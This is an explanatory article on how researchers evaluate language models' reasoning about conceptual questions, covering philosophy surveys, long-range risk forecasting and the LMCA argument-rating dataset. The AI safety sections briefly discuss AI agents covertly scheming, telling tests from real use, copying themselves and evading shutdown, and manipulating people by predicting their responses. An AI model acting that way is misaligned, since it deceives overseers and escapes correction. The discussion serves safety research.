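# Evaluating conceptual reasoning in language models without ground truth or an agreed method

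## What makes a question conceptual rather than empirical or formal?

Conceptual reasoning is reasoning about questions that have no answer anyone can look up and no accepted procedure for reaching one, such as whether people have free will or whether an AI system is conscious. People have argued about free will for centuries without settling it, but some of their arguments are better than others, and a person or a language model can be good or bad at telling which. Researchers have begun to test how well language models reason about conceptual questions. They cannot use the usual method of comparing a model's responses with the *ground truth* (a known correct answer), because nobody has it.

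A working definition comes from a small group of researchers, most of them now at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, count a question as conceptual if it has, roughly, two properties:

- Nobody has a realistically accessible correct answer to it, and there is no widely accepted method for resolving it.
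- People can still make progress on it by weighing and debating arguments.

Whether a particular chemical compound causes cancer is an empirical question. Toxicologists may not know the answer yet, and finding out may take years, but they broadly agree on what kind of evidence would settle it. Whether a particular list of requirements for a voting rule contradicts itself is a formal question, because a proof settles it and anyone who can follow the steps can check the proof. Which requirements a voting rule should meet is a conceptual question. No experiment measures the answer, and a proof can only show what follows from requirements that someone has already chosen. But there are reasons for and against each requirement, and people who know those reasons choose better than people who don't.

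A question is not conceptual just because its answer is unknown. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, has been open for more than 160 years. Cooper and colleagues list it as a clear non-conceptual case because mathematicians have always agreed that a proof or disproof would settle it. A question can also be unanswerable without being conceptual. Nobody recorded how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head the day he died, and no method could recover the number, but debate would not bring anyone closer to it.

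### How one subject mixes the kinds

Voting theory contains all three sorts of question, often within a few lines of each other. Suppose that a committee wants a rule for turning its members' rankings of candidates into one group ranking, and sets two requirements. Whenever a majority prefers one candidate to another, the group ranking must place that candidate higher; and the group ranking must not run in a circle. Now take three voters:

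- The first ranks A above B above C.
- The second ranks B above C above A.
- The third ranks C above A above B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The first requirement therefore ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, which is circular, so no rule can meet both requirements for every possible set of voters. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century, and nobody who works through the example disputes it.

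The committee still has to choose between giving up the requirement about majorities and accepting that some elections produce no clear ranking. The proof does not show which is the smaller loss. That depends on what it means to treat voters fairly, and on whether the first requirement, as written, captures what the members meant by majority rule. Cooper and colleagues place questions like these on the conceptual side of the subject, including whether a formal definition faithfully represents an intuitive idea and which of several stable outcomes counts as fair.

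A single argument can mix all three kinds of question. One text in the dataset recommends approval voting, in which each voter may vote for as many candidates as they approve of, and claims that it lets people express their preferences honestly without having to think strategically. A critique in the dataset responds with the case of Alice, who slightly prefers A to B and hates C. Her most honest ballot would seem to be a vote for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote for A alone, because voting for both wouldn't help A beat B. This step is formal reasoning. The critique also claims that such situations are commonplace, which is an empirical claim about elections. Whether Alice's vote for A alone is less than honest, and whether a voting system is worse for making her think about tactics, are conceptual questions. Judging the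 critique requires addressing all three kinds of question, and only some of the answers can be looked up.

### Neighbouring terms

AI safety researchers often sort tasks by how clearly one can tell success from failure. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Conceptual questions lie towards the fuzzy end, but many fuzzy tasks are not conceptual, including one of the paper's examples, deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Hardly anyone could write down the exact rule for what makes an image an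 image of a bus, yet people can look and agree without needing an argument.

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about a narrower group, which they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. These tasks need not be conceptual either, because people can be systematically wrong about empirical matters. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed to carry light waves, although they had no good evidence for it. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists in 1850 misjudged the question, but they would have agreed that experiments bear on it. Even so, the change of mind was not purely empirical. Some physicists amended the aether theory to fit the 1887 result, and Einstein's contribution included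 a conceptual analysis of what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time.

Conceptual questions arise outside philosophy too. Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* uses "conceptual research" for any research that is hard to evaluate through empirical feedback or formal methods, and treats philosophy as a smaller area within it. Philosophy in this smaller sense includes working out how a concept extends to unfamiliar cases. For example, a philosopher might propose that knowledge is justified true belief, then test the proposal on someone who reads the right time from a clock that, unknown to them, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The belief is true and seems justified, but few people would call it knowledge. Judging whether a laboratory result is evidence of how an AI system will behave once people rely on it doesn't require defining a concept, but it also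 rests largely on argument. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* likewise finds philosophical reasoning in research that isn't usually classed as philosophy, such as work in fields that do not yet have a settled paradigm.

Testing a definition against counterexamples and revising it in response is called conceptual analysis, and it is one of several methods for working on conceptual questions. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models practise it on 20 concepts. One copy of a model gave counterexamples to a definition, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. A model could do this well and still be poor at, for instance, comparing two long-range forecasts.

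The concept reasoning tested in *CR-LLM* shares little more than its name with the conceptual reasoning discussed here. Li, Liu and colleagues built 2,167 items to test how well models handle the concepts needed to understand the world. An item for the concept "surgeon", for example, might check whether a model takes a surgeon to be a kind of doctor. These items have right answers, as do the puzzles about abstract visual patterns that are also called conceptual reasoning in parts of machine learning.

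### How firm the boundary is

The phrase "widely accepted method" is ambiguous, because people can agree on how to criticise answers to a question without agreeing on how to answer it. For example, economists who want to value cleaner rivers, which have no market price, ask people what they would pay. They can't compare the replies with a true value, so they check whether the replies vary as theory predicts. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose the same checks for language models, which now receive many questions about what a policy is worth or how to weigh competing values. They gave six models a published survey on water quality and tested whether demand fell as the price rose, and whether willingness to pay responded to income and to the size of the improvement. Two older models failed the most basic of these tests at a household income of $75,000. The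 two newest passed every test of theoretical validity that could be scored.

These tests are an accepted method of a kind, but they do not resolve the question of value. If a model doubled every sum it was willing to pay, its demand would still slope downwards and its answers would still rise with income. Different answers can therefore pass the same tests, and the two newest models differed on a further check, convergent validity (whether different measures of the same thing agree). The definition makes most sense if "method" means a procedure that leads to an answer. A question is then still conceptual if tests can only rule out bad answers to it, and such tests are among the more useful tools for studying it.

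Whether a question is conceptual can also change over time. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition as covering questions with little empirical evidence and no "(practically) verifiable answer", so that people have to rely heavily on argument. "Practically", like "realistically" in the earlier version, makes the definition depend on what someone can check now with reasonable effort. The question of how many people will live on Mars in 2150 is conceptual for anyone who has to plan around the answer today, but in 2150 the answer will be easy to find and the question will no longer be conceptual, even without any philosophical advance.

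Other questions stop being conceptual when someone finds a method for answering them and others come to accept it. Logic and physics were both once parts of philosophy. AI Impacts describes the central move of philosophical thinking as finding assumptions that split a domain into parts that people can study separately. If that is right, good conceptual work tends to turn some conceptual questions into questions of another kind, and philosophy at any given time consists of the questions for which this has not yet happened. The class may then be only a list of what people currently find difficult, with nothing deeper in common. This matters little for testing models, because a tester needs to know whether anyone can check the response, and that depends on the methods available at the time of the test.

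Some questions may always remain conceptual. Carlsmith asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to the case. People may still care a great deal about how the question is decided, and want it decided by a way of reflecting that they recognise as their own. The phrase "no accessible ground truth" covers both questions whose answers are out of reach and questions that have no answer. The definition does not require anyone to know which kind they face, which is useful because that is often a conceptual question too.

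The requirement that arguments make progress is the hardest to verify, because it is difficult to distinguish progress from a mere change of opinion without the right answer. The group's own wording is sometimes guarded. In MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, conceptual tasks are those where "we nonetheless feel like we can make progress". The research organisation Epoch AI makes a claim that is easier to test, which is that people in conceptual domains often contest the final answer but can still judge the quality of individual arguments. If so, several people who judge the same argument separately should tend to agree. Drucker and Mahowald found something like this on a small scale. Their human experts were moderately consistent about which counterexamples were valid, even though some of the concepts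 had no stable definition. Such agreement does not prove that the judges are right, but the agreement would be surprising if the quality of an argument were only a matter of taste.

### Why anyone measures it

Most of the interest in evaluating conceptual reasoning comes from people who want AI systems to help reduce the risks of AI. As Cooper and colleagues explain, current training methods depend on abundant data and reliable feedback, so models are typically worse at tasks whose results nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. Many of the tasks in reducing AI risk are of this kind, and deliberately improving a skill requires some way of measuring it. Bowkis and colleagues give a second reason, arguing that AI agents doing safety research could produce compelling but badly wrong assessments without any intent to deceive, because so much of the work consists of judgements that people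 are poor at checking. People disagree about whether it is wise to improve this ability ahead of others. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that present systems are safe in large part because they are weak at it. But anyone who believes that has as much reason to track the ability as people who want to improve it.

Researchers usually compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Cooper and colleagues have built three. LMCA contains arguments rated by human experts, ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences fit together, and DTBench contains multiple-choice problems about decisions that involve predictions or copies of the decider. In many such tests, the model writes a chain of thought, working through the problem step by step before answering. When there are too many texts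 for people to read, researchers often use a judge model, a language model that rates texts in their place.

Scores also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, for example through better instructions, repeated attempts or a little extra training. Cooper and colleagues point out that models presumably learn from text that contains both good and bad conceptual reasoning. A model may therefore be capable of good conceptual reasoning but not produce it when simply asked a question, so a low score may reflect how the question was asked as much as the model's ability.

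## Why do philosophy, far-future forecasting and AI safety lack ground truth?

Philosophy, far-future forecasting and AI safety all contain questions whose answers nobody can look up, but the answers are missing for different reasons. No observation would show whether people have free will. The question of whether humanity will survive this century will have an answer by 2100, but people who want to reduce the risk have to act long before then. Someone could find out whether a very powerful AI system is safe by releasing it and watching what it does, but an unsafe system could do serious harm during the test. Anyone testing language models on such questions needs a substitute for the right answers, and which substitute will work depends on why the answers are missing.

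### Disagreement among philosophers

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about rational choice, shows that some questions can't be settled by any observation. A predictor that is right 99% of the time sets out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and it contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. People who take only the closed box go home with $990,000 on average, and people who take both go home with $11,000. Some philosophers conclude that you should take one box. Others reply that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so taking both leaves you $1,000 better off either way. Running the experiment wouldn't help, because both sides agree about how much money each group would make but disagree about what makes a choice rational.

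*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports how professional philosophers answered this and 99 other questions in 2020. Of the 7,685 people invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Respondents could accept or lean towards more than one answer, so the percentages for a question can add up to more than 100%.

| Question | Accepted or leaned towards | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
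| What matters most in ethics? | Character (virtue ethics) 37%, duties (deontology) 32%, results (consequentialism) 31% | 18% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes (moral realism) 62%, no 26% | 12% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 52%, no 32% | 16% |
| Does time really pass? | No (B-theory) 38%, yes (A-theory) 27% | 36% |
| Newcomb's problem | Two boxes 39%, one box 31% | 30% |

Opinion was less divided on some questions. About 80% held that there is an external world and that people can know about it, and 82% rejected the idea that any AI system of the time was conscious. But 39% accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 27% rejected this.

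These splits rule out the simplest way to get an answer key, which is to ask an expert. If one of the two standard answers to Newcomb's problem is right, a philosopher picked at random from those who answered has at most a 39% chance of having chosen it. If the key used the most popular answer, it would depend on who was surveyed. About 80% of the respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking universities. Bourget and Chalmers left out non-Western questions because they could not find enough that were widely familiar and suited to multiple choice. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay observes that philosophers disagree even within the analytic tradition, and disagree more across all the world's traditions, so much of human philosophy must be wrong.

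Disagreement today does not show that philosophers will still disagree in a century. Thirty of the questions had also appeared in a 2009 survey, so Bourget and Chalmers could measure how far support for each view had shifted relative to its rivals. Among people who answered both times, most shifts were under two percentage points. Across comparable departments, the largest shift was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for knowledge are the same in every context. The views that gained more in departments than among individuals were often popular with younger philosophers, so part of the change came from new people joining the departments.

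Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and a shift in opinion over that period may not be progress. Support for non-classical logic, for example, rose by 6.7 points on the same measure, which could reflect a discovery or a fashion. Bourget and Chalmers say it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't offer their results as a guide to it. Among their respondents, 42% thought philosophy had made a lot of progress, 47% a little and only 4% none. The survey may understate convergence, because questions that philosophers have settled or handed over to a science are poor choices for a survey of opinion.

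Agreement among reasoners would be useful evidence, but it would not supply ground truth. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several AI philosophers separately and trusting them where they converge, but concedes that they might not converge, since an ideal follower of Kant might reason no worse than an ideal utilitarian and still never agree with one. Carlsmith points out that people can observe where a consensus forms in ethics, but that this does not settle whether the consensus is right.

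### Whether ethics has an answer to find

Carlsmith doubts that philosophers are always looking for the same thing, as talk of convergence assumes, especially in ethics. A moral philosopher typically proposes a principle, compares it with intuitions about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together, a result called reflective equilibrium. Two people can start from the same intuitions, revise different things and both end up with a coherent view, and there may be no further fact that makes one of them right. In that case, the most anyone could say for a conclusion is that people would endorse this way of extending their concepts if they thought it through.

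For this reason Carlsmith writes about "human-like" philosophy and avoids calling it correct. He suggests that intelligent aliens would probably arrive at much the same methods as humans for judging whether a new technology is safe, because there is a fact about whether it will do harm. They might not arrive at human ethics, which could depend on accidents of human psychology. If so, teaching ethics to an AI system would be more like raising someone in a culture than like teaching physics. Carlsmith suspects that some philosophy outside ethics works the same way. For example, when science changes people's view of what exists, they may have some choice about whether to keep an old concept. People also differ from one another, so anyone who wants an AI system to reason as people would on reflection has to specify which people.

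Carlsmith presents this as a possibility, but most of the philosophers in the 2020 survey leaned towards moral realism. Bentham's Bulldog raises two objections to explaining philosophical knowledge this way. The first is that the explanation cannot cover all of philosophy, since nobody's attitudes determine whether God exists or whether time passes. That seems right. The second is that if moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, they should be easier for an AI system to discover, because what people would value is verifiable. This is less convincing, because nobody can put people under ideal conditions to see what they value, and philosophers disagree about which conditions are ideal.

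The dispute affects how to interpret human ratings of moral arguments. If there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, every rater could be wrong about them. If morality depends on what people would endorse, the considered judgements of thoughtful raters are much closer to what the tester wants to measure, but those judgements may hold only for people like the raters.

### Forecasts that come due too late

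Forecasts about 2100 will eventually have answers, but the delay rules out the usual way of improving at forecasting, which is to make many predictions, see which come true and adjust. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes forecasting threats to human survival as a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies" (measurable stand-ins) for long-run outcomes.

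The Forecasting Research Institute tried to forecast such threats anyway. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them in writing, debated them with teammates and revised them. They could earn money for persuading others.

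The organisers could not pay anyone for being right about 2100. For dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting the estimates of other experts and superforecasters. The hope is that the best way to guess what well-informed people will say is to work out the true probability. But knowing the group's habits also helps. The participants who were best at predicting others gave lower estimates of every risk. This might reflect better judgement, or it might be because superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another.

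According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that the experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

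Four months of debate hardly narrowed this gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to explain if the participants were weighing evidence methodically. They think it more likely that participants looked for support for their existing beliefs, since there was little risk of an embarrassing correction. They add that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. The format may also have limited persuasion. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and some participants complained of slow written exchanges with anonymous teammates.

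*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a smaller and more intensive follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the attention AI risk had attracted since the release of GPT-4. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between their estimates.

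The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. On their own estimates, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The gap would shrink so little partly because the sceptics thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding, as Karger, the Institute's research director, explains in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The finding would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. But a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. If the sceptics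 have a 1% chance of moving up to 1%, their estimate in the other 99% of cases must fall only slightly, to about 0.09%.

Much of the disagreement was about timing and how the world generally works. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the worried group 40%. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and whether to trust such arguments is itself a conceptual question.

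Even in 2100, it will be hard to tell whether the experts or the superforecasters gave the better forecasts of extinction caused by AI. The experts put the chance of avoiding it at 97% and the superforecasters at 99.62%, so humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03. If AI causes extinction, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Estimates can also depend on the format in which people are asked to give them. In a survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said the size of the effect surprised the staff, but expected it to be smaller among tournament participants.

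### Tests that nobody can safely run

Some questions in AI safety are empirical, such as how often a model gives false answers to a fixed set of questions. The difficult ones concern systems that could do great damage. Bowkis and colleagues discuss a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. At each stage, humans and agents would have to estimate the probability that the next agent is not covertly pursuing a goal of its own ("scheming"). Testing this directly would mean putting the agent where it could cause serious harm and observing what it does.

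As Bowkis and colleagues explain, researchers have to measure proxies instead. They can test whether the agent answers honestly, study weaker models that they have deliberately given a fault, or look for signs of deception in the agent's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the agent once it has real opportunities to do harm, and how independent the results are. If every test relies on the agent being unable to tell a test from real use, and it can, ten reassuring results may be no stronger evidence than one. Researchers trying to make models more capable have an easier time, because they can train a model, measure its performance, change the training and try again.

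The case of the luminiferous aether illustrates what is missing. Physicists misjudged the question, but they could go on testing their ideas, and experiments helped to expose the mistake at no great cost to anyone. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science has generally progressed in this way, through repeated attempts that corrected bad judgements, and that it does so less reliably in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In AI safety the correction may come too late. A developer who trusts an over-optimistic assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. (Why errors in AI-written research may be especially hard to spot is a further problem.)

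*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safety. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish harms nobody but may reveal little about its effect on patients. Someone training an AI system to make money can start with a simulated trading account, move to a real one, and then let the system try to raise the value of a whole company. Each step is riskier and more informative than the last, and a loss at any of them is usually survivable. There may be no such series of steps for aligning a superintelligent system, because nobody can release a misaligned one, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training. The safe alternative is to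 reward research that looks good to human evaluators, but this may produce flawed research that they mistake for good work.

The strength of this argument depends on how much weaker systems reveal about stronger ones. The note names this as a central disagreement, along with how large the jumps between successive models will be. A reader replied that progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases, which would make each model a better guide to the next. But smaller gaps help only if the property in question also changes gradually. If a model behaves well because it has no chance of succeeding at misbehavior, successive versions might look much the same until one does have a chance.

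A question that is too dangerous to test is not conceptual if a well-tested theory can answer it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They could not safely test this, but they could calculate the answer from a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions. Researchers have no comparable theory for predicting from an AI system's test results how it would behave with far more power, so they have to argue about what the results mean.

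### What a proxy can and cannot replace

To check a proxy, people need some cases in which they can observe both the proxy and the thing it stands for. Forecasters can get such cases by waiting or by grading forecasts made long ago. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, so far, participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions has shown no correlation with their views on long-term risk. In AI safety, researchers can compare their assessments of weaker systems with how those systems later behave, but they cannot do the same for the first system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so they have to extrapolate from the weaker ones.

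The questions that divide philosophers have no known answers to test a model against. A tester could check whether models that are good at logic make fewer logical mistakes in ethics, but not whether they more often reach the right moral theory. Bentham's Bulldog, who is fairly optimistic about AI philosophy, allows that better reasoning might only make a set of beliefs more coherent and leave a wrong starting point in place. Proxies in philosophy can therefore support the claim that a model reasons carefully. To claim that its conclusions are true, a tester must also assume that careful reasoning leads to the truth in philosophy, and nobody can test that assumption by looking at the answers.

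AI safety has the same gap, and Carlsmith gives manipulation as an example. People care a great deal about not being manipulated, but they have no clear account of where legitimate persuasion ends. A highly capable AI system might be able to predict how a person will respond to every phrasing of a question. Asking people to judge a case may therefore not help, because one explanation of it could lead them to approve and another to object, and the system may be able to predict which. Researchers could run the system for years in a safe setting, record everything it said and how people reacted, and still not know which conversations were manipulative.

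People can still know things that they cannot check directly. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know stars continue to exist after they have moved beyond the visible universe, and that the universe is billions of years old and did not begin five minutes ago already looking old. No observation could directly confirm either claim. The first follows from physics that has passed many tests elsewhere. The second, which few people doubt, depends more on a general judgement about which explanations deserve belief.

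A philosophical argument can count heavily against a position without establishing what should replace it. Bentham's Bulldog holds that philosophers now plausibly know that logical positivism is false. Logical positivists held that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or can be checked by observation, and their own principle seems to meet neither condition. Another example is average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being. It implies that adding people who live in torment would improve a world where everyone else suffers even more.

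Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of any earlier waking. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Bentham's Bulldog says one-third. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, 28% of those who answered agreed, 19% said one-half, and 53% gave some other response. Grading a model on whether it says "one-third" would therefore mostly measure whether it agrees with whoever wrote the answer key. A tester could still reasonably mark a model down for defending logical positivism without addressing the objection that the theory fails its own test.

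## How can an argument be rated when its conclusion cannot be checked?

A teacher can mark a philosophy essay without knowing whether its conclusion is true, by checking whether the premises support the conclusion and whether the essay deals with the obvious objections. Cooper and colleagues test language models on a similar task. Each item in their dataset LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) pairs a *position*, a text that makes a claim or argument, with a *critique*, a text that argues against it. Human experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on several qualities. A model rates the same critique and does well if its ratings resemble the experts' ratings. In most cases nobody has to decide whether the position is true.

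### Why arguments may be easier to judge than conclusions

The design depends on several assumptions. Cooper and colleagues think that philosophical arguments are easier and less contentious to evaluate than the conclusions they support or attack, and easier still to evaluate alongside the claims and objections they respond to. Sometimes it helps to judge one quality at a time, such as how important the criticised claim is. They also assume that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions.

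Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that moral judgements don't seem to depend only on consequences. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, but would not push someone in front of the trolley to save the same five. Or Bob could object that the theory breaks down if the universe contains an infinite amount of well-being, because helping one more person then leaves the total unchanged.

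People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on much of what makes Bob's two objections strong or weak. The trolley objection is more central, because it attacks the idea that only consequences matter, but it will always rely on an intuition that Alice may not share. The infinity objection concerns a less central part of the theory, but Bob can state it in a form that is hard to dispute. Both are sensible replies if Alice has addressed neither. If she has said she is defending utilitarianism only for finite cases, the infinity objection is almost irrelevant. If she has already explained why she accepts the theory's counterintuitive implications, Bob achieves little by just pointing out that they are counterintuitive.

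Cooper and colleagues admit that they can't easily justify these assumptions in theory, and appeal mainly to how philosophy works in practice. Few large philosophical debates have ended, but the opposing sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, discusses a 1970 dialogue in which Argle claims that holes are material objects and Bargle disagrees. By the end they agree that Argle's theory is clear and economical and that it conflicts with common sense. Bargle thinks this conflict is reason enough to reject the theory, but Argle is willing to accept the conflict.

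The dialogue supports the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but it gives less reason to hope that judging the arguments will show which conclusion is right. As Beebee points out, philosophers have no agreed way of weighing the drawbacks of a position like Argle's against its benefits. She concludes that philosophy should give up aiming at knowledge and look for positions that "can withstand examination". On her view, someone who can tell which objections succeed is already doing much of what philosophy can hope to do, even if several incompatible positions survive. People who want a single answer to act on will also need a way to choose among those positions.

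In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers whether they would recommend a short, everyday argument to a friend preparing a speech. In a separate task, workers chose which of two arguments for the same side most people would prefer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, workers' agreement averaged 0.1 for single arguments and 0.42 for pairs. Having a second argument as context probably helped, but the two tasks also used different questions, and the researchers had picked pairs of arguments whose individual scores differed by at least 0.2.

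The evidence for judging one quality at a time is weaker. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) analysed two collections in which people had rated arguments for cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality. In one collection, the experts agreed slightly more about overall quality than about any of the other three. In the other, agreement about overall quality fell between the highest and lowest levels for those three. This doesn't refute Cooper and colleagues, who claim only that separate ratings sometimes help and who chose different qualities to rate.

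### Building the dataset

The paper that introduced LMCA, dated September 2025 and posted as a preprint in July 2026, describes 951 critiques of 442 positions. The dataset has since grown, and in August 2026 Cooper and colleagues reported 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. The dataset is not public, but researchers can ask for access.

The positions cover decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics, among other subjects. In the 2025 version, Cooper and colleagues adapted 168 of them from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Language models wrote most of the text for another 68. Volunteers supplied 41 from their philosophy coursework, the researchers wrote 27 by hand, and 28 came from other datasets, mostly transcripts of competitive debates.

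Models also wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. For some of these, the researchers had models write many critiques and had their best judge models rate them all. They kept the critiques on which the judges disagreed most, because at least one judge must be wrong about each. They also kept some that the judges had rated highly, including some that didn't deserve it, so the dataset contains mistakes that good judges share. People made the final selection by hand, looking for variety and interest. This makes the test harder than a random sample would be. It may be hardest for models that resemble the judges, since the researchers looked for those judges' mistakes.

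Raters do not see who or what wrote a critique, although some early ratings predate this rule and a model's style is often easy to recognise. They usually see all the critiques of a position in a row. A short position and critique take about 5 to 15 minutes to rate. Emery Cooper has rated nearly every critique, and other researchers have independently rated some of them. When two raters differ widely, they discuss the case and may add a revised rating, but the original stays in the dataset. Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest judge models. This should catch oversights, but it is less likely to catch mistakes that the models also made, because she looked mainly where they disagreed with her.

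Earlier collections of rated arguments are often larger than LMCA, but their arguments are shorter and simpler. For *Which argument is more convincing?* (2016), Habernal and Gurevych had about 3,900 crowd workers compare 16,927 pairs of comments from debate websites. The comments were 10 to 110 words long, and workers were supposed to choose the more convincing one without judging whether it was true. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), Gretz, Friedman and colleagues collected 30,497 arguments of at most 210 characters each. Ten workers per argument said whether they would recommend it for a speech, and their average agreement was only 0.12. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) notes that asking one simple question did not seem to help people agree, and describes a collection that, like LMCA, scores several qualities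 separately. An argument of one or two sentences has little room for a subtle mistake, and a convincing argument can still be a bad one. LMCA raters have to work out whether a critique's claims are true and how much they weaken what it criticizes.

### The seven ratings

The rubric, the written criteria for the raters, defines seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Rating | What the rater judges | A score of 1 means |
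|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | The position collapses if those claims are false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | It refutes them completely |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true | It contains no false claims |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means | Its meaning is reasonably precise |
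| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument | All of it is filler |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one problem | It does |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | It refutes the position and is otherwise of high quality |

A critique can do well on some of these scores and badly on others. For example, one that makes only true but trivial points can score 1 for correctness and 0 for strength. A dense proof can have perfect clarity even if it takes an hour to follow. A bad argument does not count as dead weight, because it is still an attempt to argue. The single-issue score describes a critique's form rather than its quality.

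A numerical example makes centrality and strength easier to understand. Suppose someone's position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either of them is. The chance that both are false is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, so the position supports Z at 75%. If X is false, Z depends on Y alone and falls to 50%, losing 25 of its 75 percentage points. A critique that attacks only X therefore has a centrality of one third. A critique that attacks both X and Y has a centrality of 1, because the position gives no support to Z without them.

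If the critique completely refutes X, its strength is 1. If it only halves the probability of X, from 50% to 25%, its strength is 0.5. Z is then false with a probability of 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%, and true with a probability of 62.5%, which is one sixth below the original 75%. Multiplying the centrality of one third by the strength of 0.5 also gives one sixth, so the product measures how much of the position the critique refutes.

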